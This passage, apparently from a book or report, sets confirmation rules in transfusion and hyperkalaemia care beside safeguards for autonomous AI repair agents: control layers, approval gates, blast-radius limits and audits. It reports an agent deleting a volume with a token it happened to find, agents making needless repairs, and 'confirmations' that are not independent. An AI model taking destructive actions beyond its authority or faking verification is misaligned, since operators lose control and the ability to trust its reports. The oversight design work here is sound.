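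## Deciding whether to act before confirmation

Confirmation takes time, and delay can kill patients too. *Delayed Transfusions* (McCullagh, Bolton-Maggs and Rosa, 2026) reports 308 UK transfusions in 2025 that came too late or were never given. Fifteen of the patients died and 11 suffered major morbidity. The delay probably contributed to six of the deaths and possibly to the other nine.

The yearly figures for 2016 to 2025 add up to 101 deaths linked to delays. Over the same ten years, SHOT recorded only 37 transfusions of red cells from an incompatible ABO group, the kind of error that the two-sample rule helps to prevent. Staff caught another 2,949 errors that could have led to an incompatible transfusion. The checks are one reason so few incompatible transfusions took place, so these figures don't show that the checks cause more deaths than they prevent.

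Few of the 15 deaths seem to have involved a wait for confirmation. McCullagh and colleagues classify seven under miscommunication, six under late recognition of bleeding, one under equipment failure, and one under a lapse in collecting the blood. In one case, a baby delivered by emergency cesarean section was pale and in poor condition. The operating theater's refrigerator held suitable red cells, but staff did not use them. The laboratory issued another unit within five minutes, but the person carrying it had no access to the theater, and the baby had meanwhile been moved to a different ward. The transfusion began about 25 minutes after the request, and the baby died that evening.

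Sample errors were the main reason for 52 of the 308 delays, but only four of those 52 were in emergencies. The deaths are therefore strong evidence that delay is dangerous, but weak evidence that confirmation rules cause much of the delay. A rule that made every bleeding patient wait for a second sample would presumably cause more delay.

### When a high potassium cannot wait

High potassium can also kill in the time a confirmation takes. *Treatment of Acute Hyperkalaemia in Adults*, the UK Kidney Association's guideline (Alfonzo, Harrison and colleagues, 2026), cites a study of 188 emergency patients with a potassium of 6.5 mmol/L or more. Within six hours, 15% had a dangerous event, such as a very slow heartbeat, cardiac arrest or death. The median time from the heart tracing (electrocardiogram) to the event was 47 minutes. A re-run that took 64 minutes, the average at the Nepalese hospital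 described earlier, would have come too late for more than half of these events.

Every patient who had such an event already had at least one sign of high potassium on the tracing. Alfonzo and colleagues therefore advise doctors to give intravenous calcium when the tracing is abnormal, and say treatment can start before the laboratory result arrives. They advise against calcium when the tracing is normal.

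The guideline recommends insulin with glucose for any potassium of 6.5 mmol/L or more, even when the tracing is normal. But a normal tracing, normal kidney function or a blood disorder should make doctors consider pseudohyperkalemia. If they suspect it, they should send a clotted sample and an unclotted one together. A potassium more than 0.4 mmol/L higher in the clotted sample indicates pseudohyperkalemia.

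These recommendations can conflict for a patient like the man with the potassium of 7.1 and the normal tracing. A bedside blood gas analyzer gives a potassium result quickly, and Alfonzo and colleagues recommend using one in emergencies while waiting for the laboratory result. It would probably have helped that man, whose whole-blood result was normal. It helps less if the sample is hemolyzed, because many of these analyzers cannot detect hemolysis.

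Outside hospital, how soon a test should be repeated depends on the danger to the patient. Alfonzo and colleagues recommend repeating an unexpected potassium of 5.5 to 5.9 within three days and one of 6.0 to 6.4 within a day. A patient with 6.5 or more should go to hospital at once. *Emergency Treatment of Hyperkalaemia*, a flowchart for emergency teams, calls for excluding pseudohyperkalemia but also for treating an abnormal heart rhythm immediately if the team suspects high potassium.

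The tracing provides two kinds of information. In a study that Alfonzo and colleagues cite, doctors reading tracings recognized only 19% of cases of high potassium, but they wrongly reported it in only 3% of other patients. Suppose a high result has a 65% chance of being true, as in Basel. An abnormal tracing raises that chance to

(0.65 × 0.19) / (0.65 × 0.19 + 0.35 × 0.03) = 92%

while a normal one lowers it only to 61%. A normal tracing is thus poor evidence that the potassium result is false.

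A normal tracing is better evidence that the patient has time for another test. In the study of 188 patients, none of those with normal tracings had a dangerous event. But only about a third of people with severe hyperkalemia have a normal tracing, so this finding rests on perhaps 60 patients, and the true risk could be as high as 5%. Alfonzo and colleagues also warn that cardiac arrest can be the first sign.

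### Group O blood and calcium

While doctors wait for confirmation, they can sometimes take a holding action, a limited step short of full treatment that reduces harm. Ideally it is reversible. Giving group O blood or calcium can't be undone, but both are meant to be fairly safe whether or not the disputed result is true.

Group O red cells lack the A and B markers that a patient's antibodies would attack, so the laboratory can issue them before confirming the patient's group. Barnsley Hospital's *The 2-sample rule (check group)* keeps the two-sample rule in force during a major bleed without delaying blood. Until the second sample arrives, the laboratory issues only group O red cells and group AB plasma, which contains no antibodies against A or B. In Canada, Shared Health's *Two Step ABO Protocol* calls for group O red cells for any patient with no blood group on file. The laboratory asks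 for a second sample only if the patient needs more than two units.

Acting before confirmation saves substantial time. The National Comparative Audit of Blood Transfusion's *2025 Audit of Compliance with Major Haemorrhage Protocols* (2026) covers 3,792 cases of major bleeding, nearly all in the UK. The median time from the emergency call to the first red cells was 20 minutes, while patients who received their own blood type waited a median of 52 minutes for it. The 32-minute difference is only a rough measure of the time saved, because the two figures may cover different patients.

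But group O blood is scarce. Booth and colleagues describe a severe UK shortage throughout 2024 and say that stocks remain delicately balanced. They count 61 avoidable emergency uses of group O in 2025, including 22 in which the laboratory had no valid sample. One elderly man came to an emergency department vomiting blood, and staff took no transfusion sample for eight hours. When he got worse, they had to use emergency group O. Booth and colleagues consider group O the right choice once a patient in this position needs blood, but an earlier sample would have made it unnecessary.

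Staff also give D-negative group O blood, the scarcest kind, when they don't need to. In the audit, 412 of the 924 male patients who received emergency group O got D-negative. Hospitals should reserve it mainly for girls and women who might later become pregnant, because D-positive cells can cause them to make antibodies that harm a future baby.

Group O cells are not safe for every patient. They carry markers other than A and B, and people with antibodies against those markers need specially matched blood.

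A holding action gains time, but staff still have to use that time to get confirmation. The audit found 875 cases in which the laboratory did not issue blood of the patient's own group. About a quarter of these were due to a problem with the sample, usually that nobody had sent one. Staff should take the sample before the transfusion, because donated cells mix with the patient's own and can make the group harder to read.

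Calcium makes the heart less sensitive to potassium. It can improve the ECG tracing within three minutes, but the effect lasts only 30 to 60 minutes. Because calcium does not lower potassium, a repeat test can still check the first result. Insulin does lower potassium, by about 0.7 mmol/L at a standard dose, according to Granfeldt, Holmberg and colleagues in *Pharmacological Interventions for the Acute Treatment of Hyperkalemia*. If a doctor gives insulin and the next result is lower, the drop could come from the drug or from a better sample.

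Calcium can cause low blood pressure and disturbed heart rhythms, and it can damage tissue if it leaks out of the vein. Its benefit is uncertain. Granfeldt and colleagues found one study of its effect on heart tracings, in 111 patients, which showed no significant improvement in any single rhythm disorder. They conclude that there is not enough evidence to recommend calcium or advise against it.

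Alfonzo and colleagues object that most groups in that study had fewer than five patients and that doctors gave the calcium slowly, in several small doses. They still advise calcium for patients with abnormal tracings, but in 2026 they weakened their wording from "recommend" to "suggest". Group O blood is a better-supported temporary measure because it replaces lost blood whatever the patient's blood group.

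### A rule for choosing

A simple calculation can show when to confirm first. Let *p* be the chance that the finding is true, *H* the harm of treating a false one, *D* the loss from delaying treatment of a true one, and *c* the resources the check uses. Assume for now that the check is never wrong.

Someone who acts at once does harm only if the finding is false, so the expected loss is (1 − p)H. Someone who confirms first always pays for the check and suffers the delay only if the finding is true, so the expected loss is pD + c. Confirming first is better when

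(1 − p)H > pD + c

In this example, *p* is 0.65, *H* is 100 and *c* is 1, with *H*, *c* and *D* in any common unit of harm. If delay does little harm, with *D* at 5, the left side is 0.35 × 100 = 35 and the right side is 0.65 × 5 + 1 = 4.25, so it is better to confirm. If *D* is 100, the right side is 66 and it is better to act, even though the finding is just as doubtful.

The numbers don't have to be exact. With the other values fixed, the answer changes when *D* reaches about 52, so a doctor who thinks *D* is somewhere between 2 and 20 can decide to confirm first without settling on a figure. Under the same rule, immediate action is justified when the probability that the finding is true is at least (H − c)/(H + D), which is 94% when *D* is 5 and 50% when *D* is 100.

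This is why the heart tracing matters so much. An abnormal tracing raises both *p* and *D*, and both changes favor treatment. A normal tracing hardly changes *p* but lowers *D*, which favors a repeat test.

Precautions can also change *H*. Alfonzo and colleagues recommend checking blood glucose for six hours after insulin, and giving extra glucose to patients whose level was below 7 mmol/L before the insulin. These steps make treating a false result less dangerous.

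A holding action is a third choice. Suppose it adds a loss of 3 and prevents 80% of the loss from delay. The expected losses are as follows.

| Choice | Delay costs 5 | Delay costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 35 | 35 |
| Confirm first | 4.25 | 66 |
| Take a holding action, then confirm | 4.65 | 17 |

The holding action is slightly worse than waiting when delay does little harm. When delay does a lot of harm, it is much better than either waiting or treating immediately, but only if it works. In the last column, it has to prevent a little more than half of the loss from delay to beat immediate treatment, so the weak evidence for calcium is a practical problem.

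### When the check can be wrong

Real checks make two kinds of mistake. They can confirm a false finding, which leads to the harmful treatment anyway, or dismiss a true one, which leaves the patient untreated. Let *s* be the chance that the check confirms a true finding, *f* the chance that it confirms a false one, and *M* the harm of leaving a true finding untreated. Confirming first is now better when

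(1 − p)(1 − f)H > p[sD + (1 − s)M] + c

Re-running the same blood sample confirms every true result, but also 90% of the false ones, because most of the errors are already in the tube. With the earlier values and *D* at 5, the left side falls from 35 to 3.5 and the right side stays at 4.25, so the re-run is no longer worth doing even though delay does little harm. An independent sample may still be worthwhile, so this is not a good reason to treat the patient at once.

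Suppose an independent check confirms 95% of true findings and 10% of false ones. If the loss from a missed case is 200, the left side is 31.5 and the right side is about 10.6, so the check is worthwhile. If the loss is 1,000, the right side rises to about 36.6 and acting immediately is better. Continued monitoring after a normal repeat result reduces *M*, because staff can still treat the patient if the repeat was wrong.

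The formula compares averages, so it can hide a small chance of disaster. A company that could not survive the loss of its only database should not accept that risk just because the average looks favorable.

### Which repairs can go ahead

For a repair agent, the harm of a mistaken repair (*H*) depends mainly on whether anyone can undo it and how much of the system it affects. The loss from delay (*D*) depends on what the fault would do while the agent waits for confirmation. The rule applies to each proposed repair rather than to the alert, because one alert can lead to several proposed repairs with very different risks.

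Suppose an alert indicates that an online shop's latest software update is recording wrong prices, and the alert has a 65% chance of being true. The shop takes 400 orders a minute, and each wrong or lost order costs $2 to fix. An independent check takes ten minutes and costs $100. If the alert is true, the shop records 4,000 more wrong orders during the check, so *D* is $8,000 and the right side of the simpler rule is 0.65 × $8,000 + $100 = $5,300.

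One possible repair is to restore the order database from a backup made two hours ago. If the alert is false, this destroys 48,000 good orders, so *H* is $96,000. The left side is 0.35 × $96,000 = $33,600, and the agent should confirm first.

Another option is to undo the update. If the alert is false, this might cost $2,000 in brief disruption. The left side is then $700, so the agent should undo the update immediately. That also stops new wrong orders, which leaves time to decide whether to restore the database.

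The table below sorts some common repairs. Its requirements assume that delay does little harm. They are proposals based on the rule, not on trial results.

| Repair | Can someone undo it? | Blast radius | What to require first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one of many identical servers | Mostly | Small | The read-only checklist |
| Undo an update on every server | Usually | Large | The checklist and a trial on a few servers |
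| Restart the main database | Partly, since unfinished work may be lost | Large | An independent reading |
| Delete a disk that seems unused | No, unless a copy exists | Small if the disk really is unused | An independent lookup of its contents and a person's approval |
| Restore a database from a backup | No, unless someone copies the newer data first | Large | An independent reading, a fresh copy and a person's approval |

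Serious harm from delay can justify less confirmation for the first three repairs. It rarely justifies an unconfirmed deletion, because keeping an unused disk makes few faults worse. A full disk may be an exception because it can stop a service, but an agent can often add space instead of deleting anything.

Whether a repair is reversible also depends on the state of the system. An agent can normally replace a server it has shut down, but not while the cloud provider cannot start new ones, as happened during the AWS outage. The agent therefore needs to check that it can currently undo a repair before treating that repair as reversible.

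### Holding actions for a repair agent

Pausing writes stops programs from changing a database, so a fault can't corrupt more records. Customers may still be able to browse, but they can't order. At the shop in the example, a ten-minute pause would block 4,000 orders, and some of those customers would not return. When the pause ends, delayed requests may arrive together and overload the database.

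Calcium wears off by itself, but a pause on writes may continue if the agent crashes or loses its connection. The pause needs a time limit, and someone has to decide in advance what happens when it expires. Restarting writes automatically could let the corruption continue, while extending the pause could cause an outage. The agent should alert a person before the limit expires.

A snapshot, a copy of a disk or database at one moment, protects the data from a mistaken repair. It does not stop the original fault, and if corruption began before the snapshot, the copy contains it. A snapshot stored on the same disk as the original data can also be lost with that disk, as PocketOS's backups were.

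Shifting, say, 5% of requests to another site tests the diagnosis while exposing few customers to a mistake. If those requests succeed while the others fail, the fault is probably at the original site. But the shift helps only that 5%, and it helps no one if both sites run the same faulty update. Moving more traffic could overload the second site.

Engineers used another holding action during the AWS outage, limiting incoming requests so that the overloaded system that manages AWS's physical servers could catch up. That system recovered in a little over an hour, but the limits caused many requests for new servers to fail, and engineers did not finish lifting the limits until the afternoon.

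A good holding action also preserves the evidence. Restarting a program may erase the memory that would have revealed the fault, just as giving insulin changes the potassium level that a doctor wants to measure again. Even pausing writes can distort the readings on other monitors, because orders fall to zero during the pause. The agent should save the relevant readings before it acts and record the start time, so that nobody mistakes the effects of the pause for a new fault.

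### Limiting how much a repair can remove

After the outage, AWS announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove. The limit applies whether or not the readings are correct, but AWS does not say how large it is.

A limit on how many servers automation may remove can be based on spare capacity. Suppose ten servers share the traffic and each runs at 60% of its capacity. If automation removes three, the remaining seven run at about 86%. If it removes four, the other six run at full capacity, and if it removes five, the rest are overloaded. A limit of three leaves some room for error. At a quieter time, when each server runs at 30%, automation could remove six and the remaining four would run at 75%.

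The limit also keeps some broken servers in use when a large fault is real. If six of the ten have failed and automation can remove only three, three of the seven servers still receiving traffic are broken, and about 43% of requests fail. Removing all six would leave four healthy servers, which could handle at most two thirds of the traffic and might fail from the overload. The system needs more servers in this case, and a person should decide how to provide them.

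A limit on each load balancer does not cap the total removed. If a faulty monitor sent false readings to 1,000 load balancers, each could remove its permitted share at the same time. An agent that manages many services also needs an overall limit.

### An agent that can wait or escalate

Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, built an agent that can choose a repair, wait for more evidence, escalate the case to a person or deliberately do nothing. They designed it to repair as many faults as possible while keeping false remediations below a limit the operator sets.

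The agent gives each possible repair three scores: its blast radius, its reversibility (the chance of undoing it), and how much five separate predictions of its outcome disagree. It rejects a repair if any one score shows too much risk. Dai and colleagues show why a single score for expected success is not enough. In their example, restarting a database and clearing a cache both have a 70% chance of working, but the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, compared with 0.10 and 0.98 for clearing the cache.

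These scores roughly correspond to *H* and *p* in the decision rule. The harm from delay has no separate score, but the seriousness of the incident and the importance of the service affect whether the agent escalates.

In one test case, a network fault affected a payment service. A runbook (a fixed list of repairs for each type of fault) prescribed a restart that could have corrupted unfinished payments. The agent rejected the restart as too hard to undo. It moved connections away from the service instead, and the fault cleared in 52 seconds.

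Dai and colleagues tested the agent on Train Ticket, a simulated booking system with 41 services. They created 1,664 fault events of 11 kinds and trained the agent on 70% of the resulting data.

| Method | Faults resolved | False remediation | Escalated to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model with no safety gate | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| The agent with a fixed escalation threshold | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
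| The full agent | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The agent's false remediation rate was 39% lower than the runbook's, but escalation may explain much of the difference. Dai and colleagues appear to calculate the rate over all decisions, including those that the agent passed to a person. If so, at least 0.112/0.635, or 17.6%, of the repairs the agent carried out itself were false remediations, which is barely below the runbook's rate. The share of faults resolved also includes those that a person fixed after an escalation.

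The comparison with other methods that escalate is fairer. When Dai and colleagues adjusted all of them to escalate about 34% of decisions, the agent's rate was 11.4%, compared with 13.8% to 14.8% for the others. So the agent seems modestly better at choosing which cases to escalate.

The false remediation rate sometimes exceeded its target. It was 11.2% with a target of 10%, and 7.8% with a target of 5%. The stricter target also made the agent escalate 48.2% of decisions. An operator who needs a firm limit would have to set the target lower than the rate they can accept.

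The agent escalates less when the people on call are busy. At 80% load it escalated 2.8% of decisions, compared with 7.2% for the version with a fixed threshold. Each check is more disruptive when engineers are busy, which raises *c* and justifies fewer checks. But a heavy load may also mean that a major incident is under way, when a mistaken repair could do the most harm.

The agent still had a lower false remediation rate than the runbook when some of its diagnoses were wrong. When Dai and colleagues replaced 10% of the diagnoses with random ones, the agent's rate rose to 12.8%, compared with 20.6% for the runbook. With 30% replaced, the agent's rate was 15.1%. The risk scores can still block a dangerous repair when the diagnosis is wrong.

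A program, rather than real engineers, generated the records of past decisions that the agent learned from. The program usually favored suitable repairs but chose at random a quarter of the time. Real engineers make mistakes that are less random, such as repeating a familiar repair that no longer fits, so an agent trained on their records might perform differently.

Every test also began with a real fault, so the results don't show whether the agent would leave a healthy system alone after a false alert. Dai and colleagues don't report how often the agent waited, or how it performed without the option to wait. To isolate the effect of waiting, they would need to run the same agent with and without that option on a mix of real faults and false alerts, then measure how many mistaken repairs waiting prevented and how much damage real faults did in the meantime.

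## Building the rule into a repair agent and auditing it

A blood bank can enforce the two-sample rule without relying on the ward, because it holds the blood and can refuse to issue it. In electronic cross-matching, a computer determines from the patient's records whether a unit of blood is compatible, regardless of how certain a doctor is of the patient's blood group. *Safety issues related to the electronic cross-matching of blood in mainland China* lists the conditions. The patient needs a negative antibody screen and at least two matching blood-group results, one of them from the current sample. The computer must also be able to block the release of incompatible blood.

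A bleeding patient can still get blood after the refusal, because the laboratory can issue group O red cells instead. *Emergency preparedness, resilience and response guidance for UK hospital transfusion teams* advises this when the patient's blood group is uncertain.

The software that can change the system should refuse unconfirmed repairs, because an instruction in the agent's prompt is too weak. The PocketOS agent deleted a volume because it had found a token that worked, and no instruction to the model would have changed what the token allowed. A repair agent should therefore hold no credentials for making changes. It should send each request to a separate control layer, which either makes the change or refuses.

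Bilal and colleagues call this boundary between proposal and execution a "verification wall". They warn that it enforces only the conditions written into it, and that stale evidence or a defect in the checker can still let a bad change through. The control layer also needs to fetch the evidence itself, or at least verify where it came from. If the agent can fill in a field marked "confirmed", that confirmation is no more independent than a second tube filled at the same bedside visit as the first.

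### Google's control layer

Google published a design of this kind in 2026. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, divide the work among several systems. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the job of keeping large online services running.)

The first, AI Alert, intercepts an alert before it reaches an engineer. It has about two minutes to search monitoring data, logs, records of recent changes and maps of service dependencies. It can read but not change anything. It attaches its findings to the alert, with links to the source data, and may suggest causes.

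AI Operator then investigates several explanations in parallel and selects a repair. It can repair minor incidents on its own, but an engineer must accept its proposals for critical operations. After a repair, it waits for a set period, then stops if the alert has cleared or investigates again if it hasn't. When it can't find the cause, it hands the case and all its findings to a person.

AI Operator sends its plan to a control layer called Actus, which carries out the change. Actus starts with a dry run, which simulates the change to predict its effects. It also confirms that the repair refers to an open incident and checks for ongoing actions that could conflict with it. If the risk score is high or the system is behaving unusually, Actus requires a person to approve an otherwise autonomous action. Engineers can use a "Red Button" to pause all agent actions, block new ones or withdraw the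 agents' autonomy everywhere.

Most of these checks limit damage and say little about whether the fault is real.

| Part of the design | Does it test whether the fault is real? | What damage it limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alert's investigation | Partly, since it may find evidence against the alert | None directly |
| AI Operator's diagnosis | Partly, but it may rely on the same faulty data | Repairs aimed at the wrong cause |
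| Dry run | No | Unexpected side effects |
| Open incident | No, since a false alert can open one | Repairs unrelated to any incident |
| Concurrent actions | No | Collisions between repairs |
| Capacity check and rate limits | No | Overload and runaway repetition |
| Downgrade to approval | Only if the reviewer looks at new evidence | Risky autonomous actions |
| Waiting after the repair | Weakly, and too late to prevent it | A series of wrong repairs |

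In the AWS outage, an incident would already have been open when the false health-check failures began, and a dry run would have correctly predicted that some load balancers would be removed. Neither check would have revealed that the load balancers were healthy. The capacity check might still have stopped the removals, because too little capacity would have remained to carry the traffic.

Google's Detectr system looks for outages in support requests, forum posts and social media, so it could supply a reading that doesn't depend on the monitoring data. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not describe any rule that makes AI Operator consult Detectr before a repair.

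Their published results measure speed. In a randomized comparison, giving engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause cut the average time to contain an incident by 10%. AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but the published results don't include a rate of mistaken repairs.

Another 2026 design, GuardedAct, tries each repair in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, before allowing it. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) separates the diagnosis from the harm a particular action might do, and the sandbox tests for that harm. An unnecessary restart could therefore pass if it did no harm in the sandbox.

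### A comparison system for network faults

In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026), of Microsoft Azure Networking, describes agents that repair a major cloud provider's network. One agent classifies the incident, and another plans the repair, including the conditions for abandoning it. A third records the device's state and makes the change. The last agent checks the result, watches for the problem to return, and reverses the change if the check fails.

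The system sorts actions into read-only, low-risk, high-risk and destructive. Before a repair, it works out which customers a failure would affect, whether spare equipment could take over from the device, and whether other work in progress would add to the impact. It blocks any action whose blast radius exceeds a set limit and passes the case to a person.

An agent in this system can also lose authority. If its failure rate for one type of incident passes a limit, the system automatically lowers its trust level for that type. If failures rise everywhere, all the agents can go back to only giving advice. Actus, by comparison, judges each request as it arrives.

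Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood faults without help, that they act unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, and that none of the unnecessary repairs affected customers. These are the operator's own results, and Malik gives neither the number of incidents nor the method for identifying unnecessary repairs. The method matters because a healthy router that an agent restarts for no reason will pass its health check afterward, so the checking agent would record a success. At 10,000 repairs a year, a 5% rate would mean 500 unnecessary ones.

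For critical decisions, the system requires several separate runs of a model to agree, though the same false data could mislead them all.

### A complete rule

Neither company describes requiring an independent reading before a repair. The rule proposed below adds that requirement, but nobody has tested the rule as a whole.

```
handle(alert, repair):
   set limits on time, queries and repair attempts

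1  check the data
      if a check fails: use another source or escalate

2  name the error that could have caused the alert
   request a reading that avoids that error

3  classify the repair: can it be undone? blast radius? cost of delay?
   look up the evidence and approval this class requires

4  until the required evidence and approval arrive:
      take a permitted holding action, with an expiry time
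      if a reading contradicts the diagnosis, or a limit is reached:
         keep the hold and escalate

5  just before the change, re-check the target, the age of the evidence,
   other changes under way and the means of undoing this one
      if anything important has changed: go back to step 1

6  make the change through the control layer

7  watch the service
      if new evidence contradicts the diagnosis:
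         stop, undo the change if that is safe, and escalate
      if the service recovers and stays healthy: close the incident
      otherwise: escalate
```

The language model can do the reasoning in steps 1 to 3. The control layer should store the list of requirements for each class of repair and enforce steps 4 to 6 regardless of the model's output.

Step 1 is the read-only checklist, plus a check of how far each written source can be trusted. Bilal and colleagues treat approved policies and settings as authoritative, runbooks and old tickets as advisory, and chat logs and text from outside the company as untrusted. The agent may take a possible explanation from an untrusted source, but it should not make a change on that basis without an independent check.

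For step 2, blood-grouping practice has a useful list of what can differ between two readings. *A proposed decision-making algorithm for discrepancies* describes a "4 × 2" rule, which calls for two techniques, two technicians, two samples and two batches of reagent. The computing equivalents might be another type of measurement, another agent or person, another network path and another monitoring program. Each time, an agent needs only the changes that avoid the suspected error.

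The earlier decision rule applies at step 4. If delay would do great harm and the repair is easy to undo, the results of step 1 may be enough evidence.

The loop from step 5 back to step 1 could run forever on a busy system. Bilal and colleagues point out that such a loop is certain to end only if each pass uses part of a fixed budget. An agent that keeps producing empty plans might never reach a query limit, so the rule also needs a time limit.

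In step 7, the agent must check more than whether its command succeeded. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends testing whether the service meets a stated standard after the change. It also warns that an agent can keep running after its source of data has failed, so a lack of alerts doesn't show that the service is healthy. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for repair agents, sends new traffic through the repaired system for a fixed period, then restarts the service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. Triggering a fault again is too risky on most live systems, but an agent can often restart one server out of many.

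### A replica reported as corrupt

Suppose an online shop keeps its orders in a main database and two replicas, A and B, which copy every change. Customers' order-history pages read from the replicas. At 02:10 a nightly check reports that B's order table doesn't match the main database. The standard repair is to erase B and recopy it from the main database.

| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
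| 02:10 | 1 | The agent confirms B's identifier. The comparison is 40 seconds old, B was not lagging behind when it ran, and the same check passes for replica A. |
| 02:12 | 2 | The checking program could be at fault, so the agent counts orders with an ordinary query and gets the payment company's count. For 9 to 10 p.m., the main database and the payment company both have 24,012 orders. B has 23,320. |
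| 02:16 | 3 | Erasing B is irreversible and would leave only one replica. This class requires an independent reading, a fresh copy and a person's approval. |
| 02:17 | 4 | The control layer moves B's readers to A, which has room for them overnight, and starts a snapshot of B on separate storage. The hold expires at 04:17, and an engineer will get a warning half an hour before. |
| 02:31 | 4 | The snapshot finishes. The agent sends an engineer the comparison, the counts and the plan. |
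| 02:44 | 4 | The engineer approves the erasure of this one volume within the next 15 minutes. |
| 02:46 | 5 | The identifier still belongs to B, B is still a replica, the snapshot is readable and no other repair is under way. |
| 02:47 | 6 | The control layer erases B and starts the new copy. |
| 03:05 | 7 | The first tables to finish already differ from the main database. The control layer stops the copying, and the agent escalates. |

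Old damage on B can't explain errors in data that arrived minutes ago. Something, perhaps a faulty disk, is probably damaging the data on the way in. An agent that kept its first diagnosis would erase B and copy everything again.

The reading in step 2 confirmed the alert and showed which copy was damaged. The nightly check had shown only that two copies differed. If the payment company's count had matched B's, the main database would have been the damaged one, and the standard repair would have destroyed the better copy. Checking replica A could not have shown which copy was damaged, because replica A gets its data from the main database.

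The precautions delayed the repair by 37 minutes. But customers stopped seeing B's data after seven minutes, so most of that delay did the shop little harm.

### What the audit should measure

An audit needs a separate record of each stage of a repair. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* lists these stages as the diagnosis, the proposed change, the authorized execution and the verified recovery. Malesevic and Heiser, in *AI in SRE*, a shorter account of Google's principles, also want agents to explain which options they rejected. Such records can also support research, as they have in laboratories, where Kim and colleagues used more than four years of retest records to study re-runs.

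| Measure | How to count it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned findings | Confirmations that contradicted the alert, as a share of all confirmations | Careless checking also lowers the share |
| Delay added | Time from a repair being ready to the required evidence arriving | An average can hide a few urgent cases |
| False remediations | Repairs for which a reviewer of the earlier evidence finds no fault, the wrong target or a worse outcome | A healthy system looks healthy after a needless repair |
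| Emergency overrides | Repairs that went ahead without the required evidence, by team and reason | People may use shortcuts that leave no record |
| Faked confirmations | "Second" readings from the same query or collector as the first, or with no matching entry in the data source's own log | Two honest readings can share a fault nobody has listed |

Someone has to define "overturned" before the counting starts. Paxton reports that in the CAP survey of re-runs, more than 90% of the laboratories without a written definition of a significant difference left the decision to whoever was verifying the result. Two technologists could classify the same pair of results differently.

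Christopher Lehman, one of the survey's researchers, told Paxton that laboratory staff should find the reason for each discrepancy, check whether they missed a clue and ask whether they can fix the cause. The medical director then judges whether a doctor would have acted on the wrong value or noticed the error. The same review suits a repair agent's overturned alerts. If 20 of 30 came from one collector, it is better to fix the collector than to keep confirming its alerts.

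A falling share of overturned findings can mean that the alerts have improved or that the checks have become careless. An engineer can find out which by planting false alerts in a test copy of the system, much as Ovens and Naugler deliberately swapped blood results. If the agent catches 19 of 20 planted alerts in January and 11 of 20 in June, the checking has worsened.

The audit also needs to cover cases that nobody checked. Balakrishnan and Forest (2019), in *An Evaluation of Critical Values in Chemistry Laboratory Testing*, note that their study left out results just short of the critical limits, several of which would probably have been critical on a second run. An agent's audit should therefore include a sample of readings just inside the alert limits and the alerts that the agent dismissed.

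A laboratory can measure delay by comparing periods with and without the check. When Soleimani and colleagues introduced written rules for re-runs, the total delay from re-runs fell by 36% in the second month. A large company can do better by requiring confirmation for a random half of its low-risk repairs and comparing the outcomes, but it should not experiment this way with deletions.

### Why a 5% cut-off is not enough

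Some laboratories have used such an audit to end routine re-runs. Niu and colleagues describe a study by Chima and colleagues of 580 re-runs, in which more than 95% of the second results were within acceptable limits of the first and the differences would not have changed the patients' treatment. The laboratory, at a Kaiser hospital in San Francisco, stopped routine re-runs in 2008, and Paxton reports that six months of monitoring found no reportable problems with patient care. A general rule based on this would be to drop a routine re-run if it changes fewer than 5% of results.

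Whether a laboratory meets that cut-off can depend on how it defines a change. Balakrishnan and Forest studied 3,891 pairs of critical results. Only 1.3% differed by more than the allowable error, so by that definition the laboratory should stop repeating tests. But 6.5% were no longer critical on the second run, and if that counts as a change, the laboratory should continue. Most of those results were so close to the critical limit that a tiny difference moved them across it. Balakrishnan and Forest recommend stopping, which seems right, because a patient needs much the same care whether their potassium is 6.51 or 6.49.

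An overall rate can also hide a group in which the re-run is useful. Niu and colleagues' overall rate of 4.0% is under the cut-off, so a laboratory that applied the cut-off to that rate would have stopped re-running the very high glucose results, which often changed after dilution. An agent's audit should therefore count each class of repair separately.

The cut-off has a more basic fault when the decision concerns repairs, because it treats every overturned finding as equally important. The earlier decision rule gives a better threshold. If *r* is the share of findings that confirmation correctly overturns, and *H*, *D* and *c* are as before, confirmation is worthwhile when rH > (1 − r)D + c, which rearranges to

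r > (D + c) / (H + D)

The amounts in the table are invented.

| | Restart one of many servers | Delete a disk |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of a mistaken repair (*H*) | $50 | $200,000 |
| Loss from delay (*D*) | $2 | $20 |
| Cost of the check (*c*) | $3 | $30 |
| Share that must be overturned to justify the check | 9.6% | 0.025% |
| Share overturned in the audit | 8% | 0.5% |
| Decision with a 5% cut-off | Keep the check | Drop the check |
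| Decision with severity included | Drop the check | Keep the check |

The 5% cut-off gives the wrong answer both times, and the mistake over the disk is far more expensive.

For rare and destructive repairs, an audit may never contain enough cases to justify dropping the confirmation check. If an agent runs the check on 60 deletions in a year and overturns none, the true overturn rate could still be as high as 5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.025% would take about 12,000 deletions in a row with none overturned. Few companies will have that many, so most should keep the check even if it never overturns a deletion.

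### How the rule decays

Human approval is likely to be the first safeguard to weaken. If 98% of an agent's proposals are correct, an engineer who approves them all unread will be right 98% of the time and will rarely see a sign that something is wrong. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect this in code review, where they say large numbers of AI-written changes lead to fatigue and "rubber-stamping". They propose that people review designs and policies instead of individual lines. For repairs, people could approve the conditions for a class of routine repairs in advance and save individual approvals for destructive ones. Occasionally planting a proposal with an obvious mistake would show whether engineers still read the proposals.

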